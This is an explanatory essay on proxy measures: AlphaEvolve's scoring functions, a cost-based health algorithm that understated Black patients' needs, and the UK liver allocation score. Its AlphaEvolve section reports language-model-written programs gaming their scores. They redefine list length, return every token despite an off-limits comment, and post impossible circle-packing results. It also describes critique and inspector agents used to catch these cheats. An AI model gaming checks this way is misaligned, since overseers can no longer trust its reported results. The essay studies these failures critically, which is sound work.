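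How progress is measured also affects what people try to change. If the ozone layer thinned, natural selection might eventually favour people genetically less vulnerable to radiation, which would be an improvement by the standard of fitness. People who care about the lives of those already alive would try to save the ozone layer. Sen argues that measuring progress by the quality of the species draws attention away from this kind of remedy and encourages people either to improve the breed, as the eugenics movement tried to do, or to leave everything to nature.

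Sen argues that people can reject what natural selection favours, even though their judgement is itself a product of selection, because a faculty can serve purposes other than the one it evolved for. Colour vision may have evolved because it helped in finding prey, but people can also use it to enjoy a Cézanne. Similarly, most people disapprove of pain, which selection gave them, even when they see its use as a warning.

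Sen concluded that we need Darwin, "but only in moderation". Adrian Bowyer replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that nobody has that option. Evolution has enabled people to analyse it, he wrote, but they cannot escape it. Bowyer is right that natural selection continues whatever anyone thinks of it. But Sen was disputing reproductive success as a measure of progress, and people can reject that measure while still being subject to natural selection.

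## Mathematicians rewriting the score in AlphaEvolve

Unlike natural selection, an evolutionary algorithm has a fitness function that researchers can rewrite if they dislike the results, and then they can run the algorithm again. Mathematicians routinely do this with AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Like GenProg, it evolves computer programs, but a large language model writes the mutations, so they are informed attempts at improvement rather than random changes.

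The user gives AlphaEvolve a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program (usually a naive solution) and an evaluation function. The evaluation function is the fitness function, written as code that runs each candidate program and returns a score. In each round, AlphaEvolve sends the language model the problem statement and some of the better-scoring programs, then scores the altered versions that the model returns.

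Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use a graph problem to explain why AlphaEvolve searches through programs. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. The score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for any forbidden loop. A simpler optimiser would start with a random graph and add or remove one line at a time, but AlphaEvolve changes a program that draws the graph. Many good mathematical objects, including the best graph for this problem, have a short description in code, so a search through programs is more likely to find them.

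When the researchers wanted a good construction and did not mind how the program found it, they used what they call search mode. In this mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Its score is that of the best construction it finds.

Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them, beat them on several and fell short on others. The results depended heavily on how the mathematicians wrote the score. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which each touches all the others. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked faster and better than the obvious score, a count of the cylinders that touch, because it gave credit for near misses. Other scores had loopholes. Some problems require a function that is never negative, and a program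 that checks this at only a finite number of points will accept a function that dips below zero between them.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how people arrive at a workable score. The team, all at Google DeepMind, spent nine months developing a web interface for AlphaEvolve and then gave it to 11 mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, each worked on problems of their own choosing in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and could ask the developers for help in a shared channel. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments and have published several papers on their findings. The team interviewed them after three or four weeks,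 and two team members separately sorted the transcripts and messages into themes.

A participant would describe a problem, often in a sentence or two, and an AI assistant would draft the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluation function. A quick test then showed the scores and a picture of the construction, before the participant committed to a run that might last days. Most participants expected the first draft to be wrong. They would launch a short run, watch it, change the set-up and launch another. One spent little time on the description because it was easier to see what the assistant produced and correct that.

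In one exchange, a participant wanted to slice every edge in a set with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts, in any number of dimensions) as possible. The search had stalled because the score counted only complete solutions, so near misses scored no better than other failures. A developer suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges. The participant agreed that this was natural but warned that slicing 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge.

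An invented example shows why the penalty has to be high. Suppose the search minimises a score equal to the number of cuts plus a penalty for each missed edge. At a penalty of 0.1, five cuts that miss three edges score 5.3, which is better than the 6 for six cuts that miss none, so the search will favour answers that don't solve the problem. At a penalty of 2, the same five cuts score 11, which is worse than 6 but still better than the 25 for five cuts that miss ten edges, so the search can still favour the failure that is closer to a solution. Any penalty above 1 makes the best-scoring answer a complete one, because one extra cut can always slice a missed edge and adds only 1 to the score.

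Other changes to the score came after AlphaEvolve had exploited it. One participant reported that a program had created its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length". The study gives no more detail, but such a change could raise a score. If an evaluation function rewards a construction for the number of points in it, a list of ten points with its length defined as 1,000 would score 1,000. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but its programs are written in Python, where a program that defines a new type of object can also define its length. Another participant said that experiments that seemed to be doing well often turned out to involve cheating.

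Bäuerle and colleagues coined the word "intentmaking" for this process of finding and refining a goal by experiment. They argue that people typically cannot fully describe their objective before they start, and work it out by watching what the system does with each version of it.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim. The participant with the hyperplanes knew from the outset that every edge had to be sliced, and learned how to write a score that would lead AlphaEvolve there. Another knew that a value of −0.5 was the interesting region and watched to see whether the search would reach it. Both already had a goal and were looking for a formula to express it. Some evidence hints at the stronger claim too. One participant let an experiment run on to see whether simpler solutions would emerge, so simplicity evidently mattered, though it may not have been in the score.

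It is also hard to tell a mathematician who has discovered a better question from one who has drifted towards questions that AlphaEvolve handles well, which would be closer to Nguyen's value capture. The study cannot settle this because it had no comparison group and its authors built the system. The participants faced no strict limits on computing, and people who pay for each run may not be able to revise a score as freely.

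### What the checks caught and missed

Researchers can use repeated runs to correct a misstated objective only if somebody notices that the winning program exploits the error. With tens of thousands of programs in one experiment, many of them more than a thousand lines long, nobody can read them all, so they have added automatic checks.

The interface in the DeepMind study included a critique agent, a language model that checked the set-up before launch for patterns the developers knew were exploitable. Participants found it helpful, but exploits still commonly appeared during the runs, and the study doesn't report how many the agent caught.

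The check missing from an evaluator can be as simple as the length of a list. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that decide which tokens to keep when there isn't room for all of them. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve, and scored each program by how well the language model then did on a test of long texts. Each program was supposed to rank the tokens and return the top *k*, but in two runs a mutation deleted the few characters that cut the list down to *k*, so the program returned every token. The evaluator didn't check the list's length, so the language model kept its whole memory and scored 95.6, about what it scores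 when nothing is discarded.

Poudel and colleagues added that check, repaired both programs and tested them again with 88 per cent of the cache discarded. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, against 84.6 for the best policy the researchers had developed. The trick then reappeared in a longer run. By step 1,073 the search had found a legitimate program that scored about 90.7, but by step 1,264 it had been overtaken by a program that again returned every token and scored 95.6. The search had changed a part of the code that a comment marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the comment, and its standard prompt to the language model did not mention the restriction. Poudel and colleagues blame both failures on a rule the evaluator did not enforce, which suggests that the length check was not running in the later experiment, though they do not say so.

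A length check catches only one kind of cheat. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tests a more general check in a system called Vesper. After a program is scored, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs the agent rejects cannot become parents. The test problem was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square of side 1 with the largest possible sum of radii.

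The inspector rejected about 8 per cent of the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and about 17 per cent when the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It rejected none written by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more, which fits what others have seen in trained coding agents, but they tested only two models on one problem, with two runs in each condition. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it may have missed cheats in programs written by the same model.

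Without the inspector, the stronger model's runs recorded scores above ten billion. Even if 26 equal circles could fill the square completely, their radii would add up to only about 2.88, so simple arithmetic is enough to reject such scores. The researchers discarded every score above 3 from these runs. The best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the stronger model's best with the inspector. These figures don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the inspector improved the stronger model's results. An inspector should be most useful for catching false scores such as 2.7, which is higher than any known packing achieves but not obviously impossible. The researchers do not report how many false scores of this kind the inspector missed, or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

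In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) had to rule out programs that only looked correct, because their programs calculate with encrypted data and a subtle error might expose it. They therefore treated correctness and security as constraints and used speed as the score. Within 24 hours AlphaEvolve had made one central operation 2.5 times faster. The largest single gain came from removing a conversion step that was unnecessary as long as the inputs stayed between 0 and 255. A finite set of tests cannot show that this kind of condition always holds, so a programmer reviews the winning program before it goes into the library. Gorantala and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to prove automatically that the new code always does the same as the old.

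### Whether a better bound is what mathematicians want

Once code is correct and secure, engineers mostly want it to be fast. Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, and AlphaEvolve's score usually doesn't measure that. Bäuerle and colleagues complain that a system that returns an opaque 1,000-line program or an unexplained table of coordinates answers the query without advancing anyone's understanding.

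*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) illustrates the difference with two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations, and Évariste Galois explained which equations can be solved that way. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Galois would have earned little credit under a score that counted solved problems, because he was working on a question Abel had already answered.

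Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve on the 67 problems, has tried to write down what such a score leaves out. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time he thinks of a way to meet it badly. People already regularly send mathematicians wrong proofs of famous conjectures, so the proofs must be verified. A computer might verify a long proof that nobody understands, so the results must also be clearly communicated. But an AI-polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so readers don't know where to slow down. Other mathematicians must therefore digest and accept the result, and eventually work it into the field's standard theory.

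In the past these goals went together, so the number of problems solved was a fair proxy for the rest. Someone who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution, invented a technique and taught it to students. Tao expects AI to break this link, as Goodhart's law would predict. There are early signs of this in an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of these, no expert has yet volunteered to check the proof, and some submitters say they are not qualified to check it themselves.

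AlphaEvolve's defenders can reply that its records are correct and useful. Anyone can confirm that a graph has the right number of lines and no triangles without understanding the program that drew it. An opaque construction can also lead to an explanation. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, it found a set slightly smaller than any published before. Google's Deep Think, an AI reasoning system, then produced a proof and an exact formula for the set's size, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves that explained an irregularity in the set's size. That proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

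On a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve used complicated surfaces to build a construction that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, used some ideas from probability, and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's or any earlier one. Tao has written it up in a separate paper.

The score helped in these cases. In what they call generalizer mode, the researchers scored each program on its average result over many grid sizes instead of its best set in one grid, which favours a general pattern over a trick that works once. This doesn't reward clarity directly, since the complicated surfaces did well under it, and people still had to recognise what was worth simplifying. The researchers chose to describe these successes at length, and they do not say how many of the 67 problems led to new understanding.

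A better bound is therefore a reasonable objective for a search whose results mathematicians then study. It would not suit the profession as a whole, even with every loophole closed, because it covers only part of what mathematicians value. Tao wants them to give less credit for being first with a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and consolidating results. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

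## Health-care cost as a measure of medical need

Hospitals looking for the patients who most need help cannot easily measure how ill somebody will be next year, but insurers' records already show what that person's care has cost. American health systems therefore often use predicted cost as a proxy for need. The difficulty is like the one Tao found in counting solved problems. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the scores from one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind understated the needs of Black patients, even though the algorithm predicted their costs accurately.

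Hospitals used the scores to fill places in "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited because the help is expensive. Ideally a hospital would choose the people who would gain most, but it would have to estimate how each person would fare with and without the help, as some schemes for allocating livers try to do with predicted survival. Health systems usually assume that the people with the greatest needs will gain most, so they only have to predict need. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

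The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year, so its label (the quantity a model learns to predict) is cost. The claims data include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the system prompted their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

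### Sicker at the same score

Outside researchers rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, objective and scores together with what later happened to the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculate that the difference in diabetes alone implies 30 per cent higher mortality for Black patients.

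To estimate how many Black patients the scores excluded, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

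The simulation behind the second figure used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. People often misread the figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the rise to changing the label from cost to illness. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness, the share was 26.7 per cent.

### How an accurate prediction goes wrong

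The algorithm's stated job was to predict costs, and it did so well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The problem was that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

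Two invented patients, Ann and Beth, have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Ann lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, so her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth has no car and loses pay when she takes time off, so she misses appointments, and her care costs $8,000. If nothing changes, a perfect cost model will predict those same costs for next year. With a cut-off of $10,000, only Ann gets the extra nurse.

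Beth would need a fifth condition to reach the cut-off and a sixth to match Ann's score. At the same score, people with Beth's access to care are therefore sicker than people with Ann's, which is the pattern Obermeyer and colleagues found. Leaving race out of the data does not help, because last year's bills already show that Beth gets less care.

A less accurate model would treat the two women more fairly. If it saw only the number of conditions and assigned each the average cost of $2,500, it would predict $10,000 for both women. Each prediction would be off by $2,000, but equally ill people would get equal scores. Adding past bills would make the model more accurate but push Beth below the cutoff. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to examine which inputs a model should have when its label is biased.

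Several things could explain why equally ill Black patients receive less care. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, even for people with insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have, on average, less trust in the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

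### Three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the researchers measured the share of each outcome that the highest-scoring 3 per cent of patients accounted for.

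| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, but the others did almost as well. The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, but a developer who looked only at the first three columns might have thought that the choice of label mattered little.

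At the hospital, doctors made most of the enrolment decisions after seeing both the score and the patient's records. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores, at the same rates as the doctors, would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent. The doctors therefore did little to correct the score.

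After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This was a test on existing data, and the paper describes a version for customers only as a goal. The paper also does not give the index's weights, which determine how much health counts relative to cost.

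### The case for cost

The manufacturer had ordinary reasons for choosing cost. Insurers already record it for every patient, in one unit, and anyone can check the figure against what the insurer paid. Health has no such unit; a count of chronic conditions, for example, gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and someone has to decide which conditions to count. The rest of the industry had also settled on cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

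Cost also matters to those who pay for care. Many hospitals now have contracts that make them bear some of the cost of their patients' care, and they run care management partly to save money. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm under the name Impact Pro. When the study came out, UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do," according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

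Given that statement, the objective was unsuitable rather than misstated, although a hospital that believed it was buying a measure of medical need might disagree. The statement also doesn't address the complaint, which was about using cost to measure need, not about how well the model predicted cost.

Total cost is a doubtful choice even for a payer who cares only about money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care. A payer therefore wants to find the patients with high avoidable costs. The patients selected by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7 per cent of avoidable costs, barely more than the 18.2 per cent for the model trained on chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable cost beat both, and selected about 50 per cent more Black patients than the total-cost model. The interests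 of the payer and the patients conflict less than the defence implies, but they still conflict, because the chronic-conditions model selected the highest share of Black patients and found the smallest share of avoidable costs.

Actuaries have tended to look for the fault in the data. The American Academy of Actuaries' *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) attributes unintended bias to the data behind an algorithm, and adds that bias requires a human element. In this case the cost data were correct, and the human element was the decision to use them as a measure of need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

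### When health is measured unequally too

Later research supports the finding that the gap depends on the label. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fits two simple models to the original study's inputs, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of chronic conditions. It converts both predictions into numbers of conditions so that their errors can be compared. The gap was 0.47 conditions smaller (± about 0.12) with the health label, in a population that averaged 1.35 conditions. Developers may not need much data to make such a comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available.

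But these comparisons use recorded illness as the measure of true illness, which favours a model trained to predict recorded illness. A chronic condition enters the records only if somebody diagnoses it. If Beth has missed so many appointments that nobody has tested her kidneys, her records show three conditions and Ann's show four, and a model trained on conditions will again rank her lower. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis, from poor care and barriers to access, among the ways medical labels go wrong. If Black patients at the hospital were underdiagnosed, the true gap was larger than 26.3 per cent.

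Researchers call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the problem in models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Doctors decide whom to test partly by their judgement and available resources, so the confirmed diagnoses come from an unrepresentative group. Checking the model only on tested patients can therefore give a misleading idea of how well it will work for everyone else. Measuring instruments can also be unequal. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and vary in accuracy between racial groups.

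An illness label is still better than cost here, because Beth's missed appointments lower her costs even for the conditions that doctors know about. But the label still depends on access to care, and it does not measure who would gain from the extra help. A patient with six well-controlled conditions may need a nurse less than a patient with three unmanaged ones.

### Vendors and regulators

A rival vendor, Milliman, tested its own models for the same fault. The models also predict cost, but they do not use past costs as an input and make little use of procedures. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages, all in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. In the top 3 per cent of scores from one model, Black patients had an average of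 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped.

That is plausible, since the cruder model did roughly the same for Ann and Beth, but the test does not show it. The Black patients in this sample cost about 7 per cent more than the white patients, although the two groups had nearly the same number of recorded conditions. These data apparently lacked the shortfall in spending that skewed the hospital's algorithm, so a model that used past costs might have passed too. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that their count leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

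On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the original study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. It was unclear what law the algorithm had broken, since it used no racial data.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later published a rule under the Affordable Care Act that bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating by race, among other grounds, through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). These tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. After a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS (2026) announced that its core protections remained in effect.

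HHS has moved the other way under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new final rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact, the test of whether a policy harms one group more than another whatever its intention, to decide whether these organisations have discriminated. The change matters for algorithms like Impact Pro because the evidence against Impact Pro concerned its effects, and nobody had shown that its designers meant to disadvantage Black patients. New York's regulators had also relied on the idea of disparate impact in 2019, when they asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not "perpetuate racially disparate impacts".

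## Years of life gained in UK liver allocation

The UK's liver transplant service tries to estimate how much each patient would gain from treatment, a harder question that ranking patients by cost avoids. Since March 2018, whenever a suitable liver has become available, a computer has predicted how long each patient on the national waiting list would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that patient declines, the next one gets it. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, expected it to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

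The score does not decide every case. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time, and that the score applies only to livers from donors who died through loss of brain function. When a donor's heart has stopped, a transplant centre receives the offer and its doctors choose the patient. The computer also sends some livers, at random, to a group of patients with conditions such as intractable itching, which survival predictions capture poorly. This group got 10 per cent of offers (491 of 4,910) in the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

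### Need, utility and benefit

The score for a given patient and a given liver is:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

Each expected total is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each day over five years, or about 1,826 days. A 60 per cent chance of being alive on day 400, for example, adds 0.6 of a day. The models that predict these chances use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, call the first term utility and the second need.

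Allocating by need, utility or benefit can send the liver to three different people. Suppose three patients would live 0.5, 2 and 3.6 of the next five years without a transplant, and 2, 4.6 and 4.8 with one. A scheme based on need gives the liver to the first patient, who would die soonest without it. A scheme based on utility gives it to the third, who would live longest after the operation. A scheme based on benefit gives it to the second, who would gain 2.6 years, compared with 1.5 for the first and 1.2 for the third.

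Most countries have allocated livers by need, partly because it is hard to predict how long people will live after a transplant, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out. Some people also dislike making treatment depend on a forecast of its results, and *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* acknowledges that there is still no consensus on whether to consider benefit at all. The argument for considering it is that a scheme based only on need may give a liver to somebody who will die soon even with the transplant.

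Allocating livers by benefit settles several moral questions. Patients get no priority for time spent waiting. A day of life counts the same whoever lives it, and a day in pain counts as much as a day in good health. The score also takes no account of how people became ill. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, cite a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, who said patients found it particularly unfair for the young to lose out. Younger patients had often had liver disease since birth or childhood, while older ones had more often developed it through choices such as drinking. Narayanan and colleagues complain that automation favours whatever is easy to calculate, since no committee would want to decide how large a penalty for drinking should be. They don't say that the score should include one. They would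 accept a scheme that simply maximises years of life if the public had chosen it democratically.

### The five-year limit

The score also stops counting after five years. Suppose Dev, 25, and Joan, 65, are waiting for the same liver, with these expected years of life:

| Patient and period | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev, next 5 years | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
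| Joan, next 5 years | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Dev, next 20 years | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Joan, next 20 years | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Joan gets the liver because she gains 2.7 years within the time limit and Dev gains only 0.8. Over twenty years, Dev gains 9 years and Joan gains 7. The ranking would depend on the time limit even if all eight predictions were exactly right.

The limit works like an extreme discount rate that gives full weight to days before the fifth anniversary and none to days after it. A gentler rule would give the later years partial weight. Dev gains another 8.2 years after the fifth year and Joan another 4.3, so Dev overtakes her once a later year counts for about half as much as an earlier one.

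The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned them that this limit would understate what younger patients gain. In its response, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group added that a long wait can deprive these patients of a career or the chance to have a family.

A short limit has some merit. Survival twenty years ahead is hard to predict, and a score that counted whole lifetimes would rank a 25-year-old above a 65-year-old in most comparisons, so more older patients would die waiting. But how much priority to give younger patients is a moral question, and the availability of data is a poor basis for deciding it.

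### What happened to younger patients

In 2024 researchers estimated how age affects the score, using the records of people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. They calculated scores for 1,808 patients, all ill enough for the waiting list, by combining their ages and blood results with synthetic data. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease, but the median score was 706 days for the younger group and 1,317 days for the older.

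Nearly all of this gap came from the predictions of survival without a transplant. The median was 861 days for the younger patients and 263 for the older, a difference of 598 days. With a transplant, the medians were 1,573 and 1,599 days, a difference of 26. Narayanan and colleagues explain that theransplant predictions are so close because about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after the operation, so almost everybody's expected survival within the limit is about 4.5 years. The score therefore mostly ranks patients by need, although its developers had introduced it to take account of survival after the operation as well.

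The UKELD scale, which measures the severity of liver disease from blood tests, makes the size of the effect easier to see. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list. In the model, some older patients with a UKELD below 49 scored high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. These are modelled scores from one transplant unit, and actual offers also depend on who else is waiting.

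Waiting times also shifted in favour of older patients. Patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and the gap grew to more than 200 days after the scheme began, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, which cites the BBC. A longer wait is not in itself unfair if the patient can safely wait. The scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups. Someone who thinks every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait could count that as a success.

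Trivedi told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 by other routes. Those figures disprove Trivedi's claim, but they do not show whether younger patients had the same chance as older patients who were equally ill.

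The prediction that younger patients will survive much longer without a transplant may also be wrong. Nobody can observe how long a patient who got a liver after a month would have lived without it. If doctors under the old system gave livers sooner to the young patients who were deteriorating fastest, data from those who stayed on the list would overstate how well young patients do without a transplant. The same selective-labels problem affects heart diagnoses. The Edinburgh researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the score less accurate.

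### Cancer that lengthened predicted survival

Patients with primary liver cancer were at a disadvantage for a different reason. This cancer usually develops in a liver that is already diseased, so it should shorten expected survival. When Attia and colleagues added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else, the patients became less likely to get an offer, because the algorithm predicted they would live longer without a transplant. By the study's measure, adding either one small cancer or several cancers roughly doubled predicted survival, and adding one large cancer increased it by about half.

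In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). The two groups have different illnesses, so this comparison cannot show how much of the excess the score caused, but the simulation shows that the score left patients with cancer worse off.

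The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They seem unlikely to have been younger, because among patients who joined the list in the year before the scheme began, NHS Blood and Transplant gives a median age of 60 for those with cancer and 53 for those with chronic liver disease. Healthier livers are a better explanation. Patients with a tumour can join the list while their liver still works fairly well, whereas most other patients join because theirs is failing. So the models could be right about each group on average and still be wrong about how cancer affects a particular patient.

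The same thing once happened with a pneumonia model, which rated people with asthma as low-risk. They had done well in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the problem before anybody used the model. The error in the liver score appeared only when someone put the same patient through both sets of models, because it couldn't be spotted by reading either set alone.

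NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022 to correct the bias. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital towards the score, although its statisticians had found this to be a significant predictor of survival in patients without cancer.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The case for the score begins with a simulation by its developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, they modelled survival on the list and survival after a transplant, then tested the models on patients whose records had not been used to build them. They worked out who would have received each liver under need, utility and benefit, and found that benefit did best when they compared deaths on the list and years of life. In the first two years of the real scheme, deaths on the list fell significantly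 and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

Survival measured from the day a patient joined the waiting list also improved. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges its schemes by this measure. If survival were counted only from the operation, a service could improve its figures by refusing the sickest patients, because their deaths on the list would not count.

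The later record is less impressive. These figures from NHS Blood and Transplant cover adults who joined the list for a non-emergency transplant.

| Joined the list in | Died or deteriorated too far within one year | Received a transplant within one year | Died or deteriorated too far within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 65% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 67% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | 71% | not given |
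| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 9% |
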